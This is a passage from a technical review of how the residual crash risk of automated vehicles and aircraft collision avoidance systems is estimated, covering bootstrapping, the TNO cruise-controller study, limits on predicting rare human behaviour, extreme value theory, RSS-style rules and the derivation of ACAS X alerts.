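The sampling density must also give some probability to every scenario in which the vehicle could fail. If it makes one kind of failure much rarer than the assumed distribution does, the estimate will usually be too low, with a misleadingly small standard error, until one such failure is sampled and given a very large weight. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* considers the same technique for test drives on real roads, where the engineer would choose routes that make hazardous behaviour by a driver-assistance system more likely and then correct the count for that choice. The paper notes that a good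 sampling distribution is hard to choose when a route has many characteristics, such as geometry, weather and traffic.

### Bootstrapping the recorded data

Bootstrapping uses the recorded scenarios to estimate how much the failure probability would have differed if the recording vehicles had met different traffic, which the standard error of a simulation does not measure. The analyst draws $N$ scenarios at random, with replacement, from the $N$ recorded, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then fits a new distribution to this sample, recalculates the failure probability and repeats the procedure, often 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the error from limited data.

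Repeating all the simulations for each fit would take a lot of computation. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* by reusing the original runs. Whether a run ends in a crash doesn't depend on how probable its scenario is, so they only need to recompute the weights, replacing $\hat p$ with the density of the new fit.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is about 2.9 in 10 million. They treated the mean and standard deviation as unknown and estimated them from a limited number of records. Nominal 95% intervals that accounted only for simulation error contained the true probability in 2% of trials with 100 records, 6% with 1,000 and 19% with 10,000. With bootstrapping, the intervals contained it in 94% to 95% of trials.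 But with 100 records, the bootstrapped intervals were 160 times as wide as the simulation-only ones, and their width was about 46 times the probability itself. The test was also a favourable case, because they fitted a normal distribution to normally distributed data.

For a crash probability, the errors from limited data and limited simulation combine by adding their variances:

$$\sigma_\theta^2 = \sigma_{\text{data}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sim}}^2$$

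If $\lambda$ is the exposure per hour, the risk is $\lambda\theta$. Provided that the errors in the two factors are independent, its variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{risk}}^2 = \lambda^2\sigma_\theta^2 + \theta^2\sigma_\lambda^2 + \sigma_\lambda^2\sigma_\theta^2$$

This breakdown helps a developer decide what to spend money on. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) proposes measuring the share of the error that comes from the input data, because more computing can reduce only the rest of the error. A Bayesian alternative to resampling puts a probability distribution on the unknown operational profile. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this when measuring how closely a set of test scenarios matches the conditions of use.

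### The TNO study of a cruise controller

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) carried out the whole calculation for a simple adaptive cruise controller, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. As in the work on scenario parameters described earlier, they used 63 hours of recordings from 20 drivers on one prescribed route. They extracted three categories of scenario, in which the car ahead brakes, another car cuts in, or the vehicle approaches a slower one. They described each scenario with two or three parameters and estimated the distribution of those parameters with a kernel density estimate.

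For each category, they ran 10,000 ordinary Monte Carlo simulations and picked the 200 that came closest to a collision, measured by the time left before impact. They built the sampling density $q$ by placing kernels on those 200 and ran another 10,000 simulations from it. They then refitted the distribution to 1,000 bootstrap samples. Each error in the table is one standard deviation.

| | Car ahead brakes | Cut-in | Approaching a slower vehicle |
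|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios | 1,300 | 297 | 291 |
| Exposure per hour | 20.6 ± 1.2 | 4.71 ± 0.52 | 4.62 ± 0.34 |
| Crashes per 1,000 scenarios | 7.32 | 1.88 | 9.20 |
| Error from limited data | 1.52 | 1.38 | 5.05 |
| Error from limited simulation | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Crashes per 1,000 hours | 151 ± 33 | 8.9 ± 6.6 | 42.5 ± 23.6 |
| Relative error of the risk | 22% | 75% | 56% |

The three categories together come to about one crash every five hours. The controller was deliberately basic, and the calculation assumes that the human driver never intervenes.

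Ordinary Monte Carlo would have needed between 23 and 52 times as many runs as importance sampling to match the simulation errors in the table. In the three categories, the error from limited data was 11, 15 and 38 times as large as the error from limited simulation, so even an infinite number of further runs would have reduced the total error in each crash probability by less than half a percent. Uncertainty about exposure also contributed little to the variance of the risk. Between 93% and 98% of that variance came from uncertainty about the crash probability, almost all of which came from not knowing the distribution of the scenario parameters well enough.

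If the error shrinks with the square root of the hours driven, reducing the relative error for cut-ins from 75% to 10% would take about 3,500 hours of recordings. This may not be worthwhile. Although cut-ins have the largest relative error, they account for less than 3% of the variance of the total risk if the errors in the three categories are independent. For this controller, a developer would learn more by recording more cases of braking and slower vehicles ahead.

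A risk estimate can depend on very few recorded cases. Shortly before hour 37, a driver travelling at about 100 km/h came up behind a vehicle doing about 41 km/h. When the researchers added this scenario to the data, the estimated risk of approaching a slower vehicle rose to a small but visible peak. The estimate rose because this one record changed the tail of the distribution, which produced most of the simulated crashes.

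The study also shows that a common assumption can understate the error in exposure. Analysts often assume that scenarios occur independently at a constant rate, so the count follows a Poisson distribution. For 1,300 braking scenarios in 63 hours, that assumption gives an error of 0.57 per hour. De Gelder and Op den Camp instead measured how much the count varied from hour to hour and obtained an error of 1.2 per hour, about twice as much. The same is true of cut-ins. Their own formula assumes that different hours are unrelated, but a statistical test gave some evidence against this assumption for slower vehicles.

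### What the TNO error bars leave out

The calculation assumes that the estimated crash probability is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many possible data sets. But the researchers report that their estimates fell as they added data, which should not happen on average with an unbiased estimator. They suggest that the cause is the larger kernel bandwidth that comes with smaller data sets, as noted earlier.

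For example, suppose a parameter follows a normal distribution and the car crashes whenever it is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 0.135%. A kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations widens the distribution and gives about 0.20% on average, which is about 50% too high. If the crash threshold is four standard deviations, the estimate is about twice the true value. Bootstrapping measures how much the estimates vary but misses this bias, because every refitted distribution is widened too. *Density estimation for grouped data with application to line transect sampling* (2010) notes that the ordinary bootstrap does not capture the bias of a kernel estimate. In the simulations of *Nonparametric Inference via Bootstrapping the Debiased Estimator* (2017), bootstrapping an ordinary kernel estimate produced confidence bands that were too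 narrow in every case.

Blurring usually exaggerates the risk, but the risk can also be underestimated, because a resampled data set never contains a scenario more extreme than the original records. Only the kernels extend beyond those records, and only by about a bandwidth or two. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much missing extremes matter when a rare event happens because the sum of several independent quantities exceeds a threshold. With normally distributed quantities and an event probability of about 1 in 100,000, bootstrap intervals contained the true probability more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 records, though with so few records the intervals were extremely wide. With a heavy-tailed distribution, the intervals missed the true probability far too often unless there were about 10 million records.

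A light-tailed sum becomes large when many of its parts are somewhat above average, and ordinary records contain many such values. A heavy-tailed sum usually becomes large because of one huge value, which the records may not contain. Fitting a curve to the tail improved the confidence intervals, but in some settings their coverage dropped to zero as the data increased, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. A cut-in is not a sum of independent quantities, so the sample sizes do not apply to driving. Huang, Lam and Liu recommend first checking whether the data look heavy-tailed, and allowing for a serious underestimate if they do and no more data are available.

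Two of the TNO study's independence assumptions may not hold. The study argues that the errors in exposure and crash probability are uncorrelated because both estimators are unbiased, but unbiased estimators can be correlated. If dense traffic produces both more cut-ins and closer ones, a data set with an unusual amount of dense traffic will overestimate both factors. The bootstrap also resamples individual scenarios as if they were independent, although they come from 20 drivers on one route. Resampling whole drivers instead would show how much the result depends on which drivers took part, but not how much it depends on the route.

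The range within two standard deviations of the cut-in risk runs from about −4 to 22 crashes per 1,000 hours, but a crash rate can't be negative. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below some limit should therefore take that limit directly from the bootstrap results, not from a symmetrical interval.

De Gelder and Op den Camp list further errors that their method does not measure, including inaccurate recordings or simulations, parameters that oversimplify a scenario, and an actual ODD that differs from the conditions in the data. The choice of kernels is another source of error, which de Gelder and colleagues later examined by comparing kernel density estimation with normalizing flows. Resampling also cannot produce a scenario category that nobody has recorded. The researchers suggest treating this as an "unseen species" problem, in which ecologists estimate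 the number of undiscovered species from those already counted. This could indicate how many categories are missing, but not how the vehicle would perform in them.

### Sensitivity to the assumed frequencies

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the calculated risk changes when an input changes. For the frequency of a scenario category, the answer follows directly from the sum $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i$:

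$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial Op_i} = \theta_i$$

So the derivative is the failure probability within the category. But the frequencies must still sum to one, which means that a category can become more common only if others become rarer. If the frequency of category $i$ rises by $\delta$ and all the others shrink in proportion, the risk changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \delta\,\big(\theta_i - \bar\theta_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

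where $\bar\theta_{\text{rest}}$ is the average failure probability in the other categories, weighted by their frequencies. For the icy-road vehicle, each additional percentage point of icy trips adds $0.01 \times (10^{-4} - 10^{-7})$, or about one failure per million trips, which accounts for the 1.9% ceiling calculated earlier. Worst-case bounds extend the same reasoning from one frequency to a whole set of distributions.

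Exposures per hour do not need this adjustment because they do not have to sum to one. In the TNO study, one more cut-in per hour would add 1.9 crashes per 1,000 hours, while one more slower vehicle per hour would add 9.2. An error in the frequency of slower vehicles therefore changes the estimated crash rate about five times as much as an equal error in the frequency of cut-ins.

Because the risk is a weighted sum, these results hold for large changes in frequency as well as small ones. The risk responds differently to changes in the distribution *within* a category. If a car crashes when a normally distributed parameter is more than two standard deviations above its mean, increasing the standard deviation by 10% raises the crash probability by about half. If the threshold is five standard deviations, the same increase multiplies the probability by nearly ten. *Global sensitivity analysis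 of rare event probabilities* (2021) reports the same pattern in a simulated example and argues that it is typical of rare events. When the parameters of the input distributions varied by 10% around their nominal values, the relative uncertainty in the event's probability grew as the event became rarer. A developer can test such changes with little computation by reweighting stored simulation runs, as in bootstrapping, provided that those runs cover the scenarios that become more likely.

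BMW's engineers distinguish local sensitivity analysis, which measures the slope at one setting, from global analysis, which covers the whole range of the uncertain inputs. Their global analysis of the partly blocked lane suggests that the automated car's own speed dominates the risk and that more accurate braking control would help little. They therefore limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane, and use local analysis to set that limit.

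### Hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* applies sensitivity analysis to a model that follows a vehicle through a whole drive. The model has eight states, defined by whether the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The vehicle stays in each state for a random time, and an accident can happen only in the four braking states. Accidents in the fast states are classed as serious and those in the slow states as minor. The researchers estimated the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers and calculated the accident probability numerically. This avoids Monte Carlo error, but any error in the estimated rates still affects the result.

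They had no reliable data on how often an automated vehicle fails in a hazard, so they varied the failure rates. When the vehicle overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000 in all four braking states, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours, roughly a year of continuous driving, was about 0.1%. Reducing the rate to 1 in 10,000 cut that probability by a factor of ten. Overlooking hazards between intersections had a larger effect than overlooking them at intersections when driving was fast, and a smaller effect when it was slow.

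The results were also very sensitive to failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to a detected hazard. The probability of any accident over the same period exceeded 3% with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, but was well below 1% with a rate of $10^{-6}$. The delay in noticing a hazard that the vehicle had at first overlooked hardly mattered, so a rough estimate of it would be enough. This ranking partly reflects the values the researchers chose to test, since a probability per hazard and a failure rate over time have no common scale.

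All five of the paper's studies varied the vehicle's failures and kept the traffic fixed, although some of the traffic data were sparse. Of the 56 possible movements between states, 7 never occurred in the recordings and another 4 occurred between one and four times. For example, the recordings contain only two cases of a vehicle going from fast driving to fast braking within an intersection. This movement has a rate of 1,800 per hour in the model, or an average wait of two seconds. Even under the model's assumption that waiting times are exponential, two observations are compatible with any rate from about 220 to 5,000 per hour.

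These rates also reflect how long vehicles waited before each kind of movement, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that the model initially ignores how much more often some movements occur than others. The two cases of fast braking made up about 0.06% of the 3,111 recorded departures from fast, hazard-free driving at intersections. If the possible movements compete at the listed rates, as they do in a standard model of this type, about 25% of departures would lead to fast braking at the intersection. Varying the traffic rates as well would have shown how much the calculated accident probabilities depend on this discrepancy.

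## Why rare human behaviour is hard to put a probability on

Suppose an engineer has recorded how far drivers stray from their expected paths and wants the probability of a very large deviation. A normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, fit the records about equally well, but the t distribution has heavier tails. The table gives the probability, under each distribution, that a deviation lies more than a given number of standard deviations above the mean.

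| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.59% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.18% | 56 |
| 5 | 0.000029% | 0.066% | 2,300 |

The probability of a deviation beyond five standard deviations is about 3 in 10 million under the normal distribution and 7 in 10,000 under the t distribution, and the engineer has to choose between them. The records may not help, because even if the t distribution is the right one, 300 independent deviations, about as many as the cut-ins in the TNO cruise-control study, have an 82% chance of including none that large.

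Theory is also little help in estimating the probability of rare human behaviour. A normal distribution is a natural choice for a quantity that adds up many small independent effects, such as sensor noise. Drifting into the next lane while reading a phone does not arise this way, and no theorem gives its frequency.

### The Caltech study of German motorway traffic

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) tested the models that automated vehicles use to predict other drivers. Such a model draws a tube around another car's expected path, and the car should have a probability of at most $\delta$ of leaving the tube. The automated vehicle then plans a route outside the tube. If the tube is accurate, the chance of a collision in that planning period is at most $\delta$.

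The three Caltech researchers found no published method in their review that set $\delta$, the allowed probability of a violation in each planning period, below 0.001. With ten-second planning periods, that allows about one violation every three hours. They put the equivalent probability for human drivers below $10^{-7}$ and argued that automated vehicles need $10^{-8}$, or one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving.

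They used highD, the drone recordings of German motorways described earlier, and cut them into ten-second trajectories. For each test trajectory, they looked for training trajectories with similar surrounding traffic that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds. They trained the models only on these close matches, so no test situation was unfamiliar. They also told the models which lane each car was heading for, which a real vehicle would have to guess. They counted an error only if it occurred within two seconds, assuming the vehicle would then make a new plan. Any remaining errors had to come from the shape of the distribution or from a shortage of data.

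The Gaussian model, which assumes normally distributed deviations, worked tolerably for $\delta$ of 0.01 or more but was highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low $\delta$. A mixture can represent several distinct manoeuvres, but each component still has a normal tail. The tubes also became impractically wide. At five standard deviations, the tube around a car extended into the neighbouring lanes, so a vehicle that stayed outside it could hardly drive alongside that car. Drivers do occasionally swerve that far, so a more accurate tail would not necessarily have made the tube more usable.

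Quantile regression does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. This study used it to find the smallest tube that contained a share $1-\delta$ of the recorded trajectories. It did better than the Gaussian model for $\delta$ above 0.1, but its accuracy fell rapidly at lower values because hardly any recorded trajectories lay outside the tube to help locate its edge.

### Trillions of kilometres

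Cheng and colleagues then estimated how much data quantile regression would need. For training sets of different sizes, they found the smallest $\delta$ at which the predicted and observed numbers of violations still roughly agreed. This limit was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so making $\delta$ ten times smaller takes ten times as many trajectories. Extending the trend to $\delta = 10^{-8}$, they estimated that the method would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

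Part of this is simple counting. To see ten events that each have a probability of $10^{-8}$, an observer needs a billion trajectories, or about 280 million kilometres at 100 km/h. The projection is thousands of times higher, probably because the method also has to learn the shape of the tube. The researchers cite a theorem from learning theory that points the same way. They give the number of examples needed as

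$$N = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(M)}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "grows at least as fast as" and $\mathrm{VCdim}(M)$ measures how flexible the family of possible tubes is. From this they conclude that other methods cannot scale better. That goes too far, because the theorem applies to a learner that must cope with any distribution whatsoever. A learner that already knows the shape of the tail can manage with much less.

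In their own check on artificial data, they fitted a Gaussian model to 10,000 points from a known distribution and tested it on 10 million more. The model predicted violations very well when the points were Gaussian, but it was far too cautious when the data included uniform noise. With non-uniform noise, violations at low $\delta$ were more than ten times as common as predicted, and more training data did not help.

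Quantile regression was instead limited by the amount of data. Trained on a million Gaussian points, it was accurate only down to probabilities of about 0.001, even though the test points came from the same distribution. At the same rate of improvement, reaching $10^{-8}$ would take about 100 billion points. An engineer therefore needs either the right distribution shape, which they cannot confirm in the tail from ordinary records, or more data than they can obtain.

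### How far the result reaches

A car can leave its predicted tube without hitting anything. It may swerve into an empty lane, or the automated vehicle may brake in time. The study measured prediction errors, not crashes of a complete vehicle, so its target may be stricter than necessary. If one violation in 100 led to a crash, a $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$ would be enough. But that would still require tens of billions of kilometres of data, far more than Waymo's driverless cars have covered.

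The extrapolation also rests on a single data set of motorway traffic, highD. The inverse relationship has good support, since it appeared on different motorways and in the artificial data. But the constant of proportionality comes only from highD and could be quite different for pedestrians or city streets.

A more basic objection is that no single component has to meet the whole system's target. Two independent components that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues reply that independence may be a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two prediction models can both fail to predict the same swerve, especially if they were trained on similar recordings. If the second model misses 10% of the cases the first misses, they fail together once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often as independence implies. An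 emergency brake that reacts to the other car's actual movement would be a better backup, though it cannot help when the swerve leaves too little time to stop.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on other data or published a direct rebuttal, but later work is broadly consistent with it. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a new kind of trajectory model that places hard limits on how far a car can deviate. As a result, the model fits data less well when the tails have no such limits. In a simplified collision test, it led to 30% fewer collisions than a Gaussian-based model when the researchers scored whole trajectories, but it did worse when they scored each time step separately.

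*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The study simulated five intersections in Leeds with artificial drivers trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Ordinary driving and near misses looked realistic, but crashes did not. At one intersection, which had eight police-reported crashes in three years, the simulated drivers crashed 27 times in five hours, or about 47,000 times a year. At another, which had two reported crashes in three years, they crashed once in five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. The other three intersections had no simulated crashes, but that proves little, because even a perfect simulator would almost never produce one in five hours.

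### Extrapolating from near misses

If a model reproduces near misses better than crashes, an analyst can try to estimate the crash rate from the near misses using extreme value theory. Engineers use this theory to design sea walls, for example by using ten years of sea levels to estimate the highest level to expect in a century. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) applies the same method to driving.

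The analyst first needs a measure of danger, such as time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles carry on as they are. Reversing its sign gives a quantity $X$ that rises with the danger and reaches zero in a crash. The analyst then chooses a threshold $u$, say −1.5 seconds, and keeps only the events above it. For a sufficiently high threshold, and under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which events exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

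$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail like that of Student's t, while a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. Setting $y = -u$ gives the probability that a near miss becomes a crash, and multiplying this by the number of near misses per hour gives the crash rate.

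The theory gives the family of curves, but the analyst still has to estimate $\xi$ from a limited number of near misses. Few of them remain if the threshold is high, but a low threshold includes ordinary driving, to which the theory does not apply.

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung and colleagues used data from 250,000 km of driving by human test drivers, and report that the estimated rate of rear-end collisions was reasonable when compared with crash statistics. The estimate depended heavily on how danger was measured. A measure of how close the car came to the point where a collision is unavoidable worked better than time to collision. The estimate also depended on the threshold for how extreme an event had to be to be included. A fit to only the most extreme events implied that these drivers were much safer than average, which Åsljung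 attributes to their training. That is plausible, but a comparison with national statistics cannot show whether the drivers were safer or the fit was poor.

Manufacturers are interested in the method. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, apply it to Volvo field data to estimate the mean time between failures. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews its use on footage from drones and roadside cameras. The method is still hard to validate because the data sets that make it attractive contain no crashes to check it against. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used recordings from Waymo's sensors and could only compare predicted near misses with observed ones. Its model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones.

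The Leeds study did have crash records. When Liu, Prato and Markkula fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaged the results, the predicted crash rate fell within the 95% confidence interval of the recorded rate at all five intersections. But the intersections had only 17 crashes in total over three years, so the intervals were wide. For example, the interval for three crashes in three years runs from 0.2 to 2.9 crashes per year.

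The predictions were also unstable. At one intersection, the average of the hourly fits was 1.79 crashes a year, while a single fit to the same five hours combined gave 0.01. At another intersection, the combined fit had $\sigma = 0.42$ and $\xi = -0.33$ above a threshold of −1.5 seconds. Its tail therefore ends at about −0.23 seconds, which implies that a crash is impossible there, although the intersection had two crashes.

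The study's printed formula for crashes per year also has a problem. It multiplies the crash probability for one near miss by the number of observation periods in a year, but leaves out the number of near misses in each period. At the intersection with eight crashes, the combined fit gives a probability of roughly 0.35% per near miss. Even 20 near misses in five hours would then imply on the order of 100 crashes a year, compared with the 2.1 the study reports. If the researchers used the formula as printed, some of the agreement with the crash records is accidental.

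A bad fit is sometimes obvious. With simpler, rule-based drivers, the estimated $\xi$ was below −1 at four of the five intersections, and the standard estimation method is invalid in that range. A fit can also look good and still be misleading. Huang, Lam and Liu's work on rare events showed that confidence intervals from a fitted tail can narrow around the wrong value.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little too late. But an automated car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all, and records of the times it did detect pedestrians are little help in estimating how often it fails to. Åsljung studied only rear-end collisions with human drivers, and calls in the thesis for tests on automated vehicles and for measures that cover other kinds of collision.

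### Replacing the probability with a rule

Cheng and colleagues propose that engineers write contracts instead of trying to learn the tail of the behaviour distribution. A contract sets explicit limits on how road users may behave towards one another. For example, it might rule out a driver appearing to yield to a merging car and then speeding up and hitting it. The vehicle must be safe whenever everyone keeps to the contract, so nobody has to estimate the probability of each possible manoeuvre.

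The best-known scheme of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced. Its rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The automated car is travelling at speed $v_r$. It may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The car ahead is travelling at speed $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_f$. If both assumptions hold, the cars cannot collide.

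Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $b_r = 6$ m/s². If the developer assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the required gap is 39 metres. If the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s², the required gap is 50 metres. A vehicle that keeps 39 metres can therefore be up to 11 metres short when the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

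A developer could avoid estimating the probability of rare behaviour by assuming the worst that is physically possible, but the car would then be almost unusable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that it would have to allow for the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the mathematics, excludes the possibility that a comet hits the car ahead and stops it dead, and few people would object. Ordinary traffic violations are harder to exclude. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers follow the RSS rules at all times.

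Setting limits on the behaviour to assume of other road users still requires a judgement about how often that behaviour occurs. The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, such as a maximum braking rate for the car ahead. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which an overview by IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition gives no minimum rate. Maximum pedestrian speeds in the literature that IEEE reviewed ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for people running across an intersection. IEEE's working group has since completed an amendment to the standard and separate guidance on applying it.

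*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) derives numerical limits from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. Each limit is the largest value observed. The recordings contained 4,416 cases of pedestrians beside the car. If these were independent, the next pedestrian would have about a 1 in 4,400 chance of exceeding any given limit. The recordings contained only 73 cases of cyclists beside the car, and the resulting limit on sideways speed was zero, so a vehicle that relied on it would assume that cyclists never swerve.

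A rule does make the statistical task easier. If the vehicle never fails while everyone keeps to the rule, then

$$\theta \le P(\text{someone breaks the rule})$$

The developer no longer needs the whole distribution, only the probability on the right. To show with 95% confidence that it is below $10^{-8}$ per encounter, the developer would need about 300 million independent encounters without a violation, far fewer than the 100 billion points that quantile regression would need in the artificial example. But real drivers will probably break any practical rule more often than once in 100 million encounters. The developer then has to show what the vehicle does when they break it, which again requires knowing how they behave.

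### Combining rules and frequencies

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using probabilities for some parts of the environment and worst cases for others. Naturalistic variables, such as the weather, have distributions that hardly depend on what the automated system does, so a developer can estimate them from records. When variables are adversarial, meaning that they depend strongly on the system, as when people deliberately try to defeat its safety measures, the developer assumes the worst behaviour that laws and expert knowledge do not rule out.

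He and colleagues classify the driving of surrounding vehicles as naturalistic, which assumes that the automated car does not affect its parameters. But drivers may cut in more often once they learn that a certain kind of car always gives way, and recordings made before such cars were common would not show this.

For the probabilistic part, the proposal adds an allowance for each source of error to the simulated failure rate $\hat\theta$, and requires the total to stay below the permitted rate $\theta_{\max}$:

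$$\hat\theta + E_{\text{sampling}} + E_{\text{system}} + E_{\text{environment}} < \theta_{\max}$$

The allowances cover the finite number of simulation runs, differences between the simulated and real vehicle, and differences between the simulated and real environment. The last is the error described earlier, which no amount of importance sampling removes. He and colleagues suggest first proving mathematically that the system is safe in as many scenarios as possible, then simulating only the rest. Their analysis shows that this reduces the sampling error but leaves the environment error unchanged. The environment error comes entirely from scenarios in which the system fails, which have the fewest records, so the proven scenarios contribute nothing to it.

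They hope to reduce it with generative models of traffic and to measure it by estimating the ratio between the real and simulated densities. Cheng and colleagues were sceptical of generative models because they can fail to learn the true distribution even when training appears to have succeeded. The simulated crashes in Leeds support that doubt. Estimating the density ratio for rare behaviour also requires real recordings of that behaviour. Without them, a developer can only assume a limit on how far the real distribution could be from the assumed one and calculate the worst case within that limit, which is the idea behind ambiguity sets.

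## Testing a design against deliberately wrong models in aircraft collision avoidance

In the driving examples so far, engineers use an assumed distribution to assess a finished vehicle. In the newest aircraft collision avoidance systems, the distribution also shapes the design, because a computer works out the alerts from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. An error in that model can make the system less safe and its assessment too favourable. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looked for such errors by testing their designs in simulated airspace that differed from the model in known ways.

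### Encounter models

Mid-air collisions involving jet airliners happen about once in 650 million flight hours (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). These collisions are too rare to show which of two collision avoidance systems is safer, so developers simulate encounters using an encounter model, which is a statistical model of how aircraft move when they come close to each other.

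To build an encounter model, analysts search radar tracks for close encounters, extract variables such as altitude, airspeed and turn rate, and fit two Bayesian networks to them. One network describes the starting conditions, and the other describes how speeds and turn rates change from moment to moment. The US models that preceded the newest systems used nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. Some models generate the two flight paths jointly because air traffic controllers often influence both aircraft, while others generate them separately for aircraft that fly by sight without a controller's intervention.

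The simulations usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. Radar records contain few near mid-air collisions, partly because existing avoidance systems prevent them. New kinds of aircraft may have no suitable records. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, notes that developers of a system for uncrewed aircraft used encounter models based on crewed ones.

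### How ACAS X derives its alerts

Regulators require large airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows hand-written rules. TCAS projects both aircraft's current paths forward in straight lines and, if the projected paths come too close, tells the pilot to climb or descend. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

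The collision avoidance rules have become hard to change. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) notes that nobody remembered the justification for some of them. It proposes that engineers concentrate on modelling aircraft behaviour and let a computer find the best alerts. This work led to the ACAS X family of systems, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft.

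*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early prototype. The prototype represents an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft meet horizontally and the advisory currently displayed. A grid divides these variables into 8.7 million states. The cost function assigns 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to a first alert, with similar small costs for strengthening or reversing an advisory. The designers acknowledge that they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily".

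Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet. For each state $s$ with $k$ seconds left, it calculates

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $a$ is a possible advisory, or silence, and $C(s,a)$ is its immediate cost. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the encounter will be in state $s'$ one second later, and $J_{k-1}(s')$ is the expected cost from there on. $T$ depends on the assumed distribution.

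Suppose an intruder is climbing towards another aircraft's altitude. It may keep climbing and pass safely above, or it may level off in the other aircraft's path, which the model gives a probability of 10%. If the system stays silent, the expected later costs are 0.005 if the intruder keeps climbing and 0.20 if it levels off. If the system tells its pilot to descend, they are 0.002 and 0.03. Silence therefore costs

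$$0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.0245$$

and the advisory costs

$$0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.002 + 0.1 \times 0.03 = 0.0148$$

so the system tells the pilot to descend. If the model gave levelling off a probability of only 2%, silence would cost 0.0089 and the advisory 0.0126, and the system would stay silent. The decision changes at about 4%.

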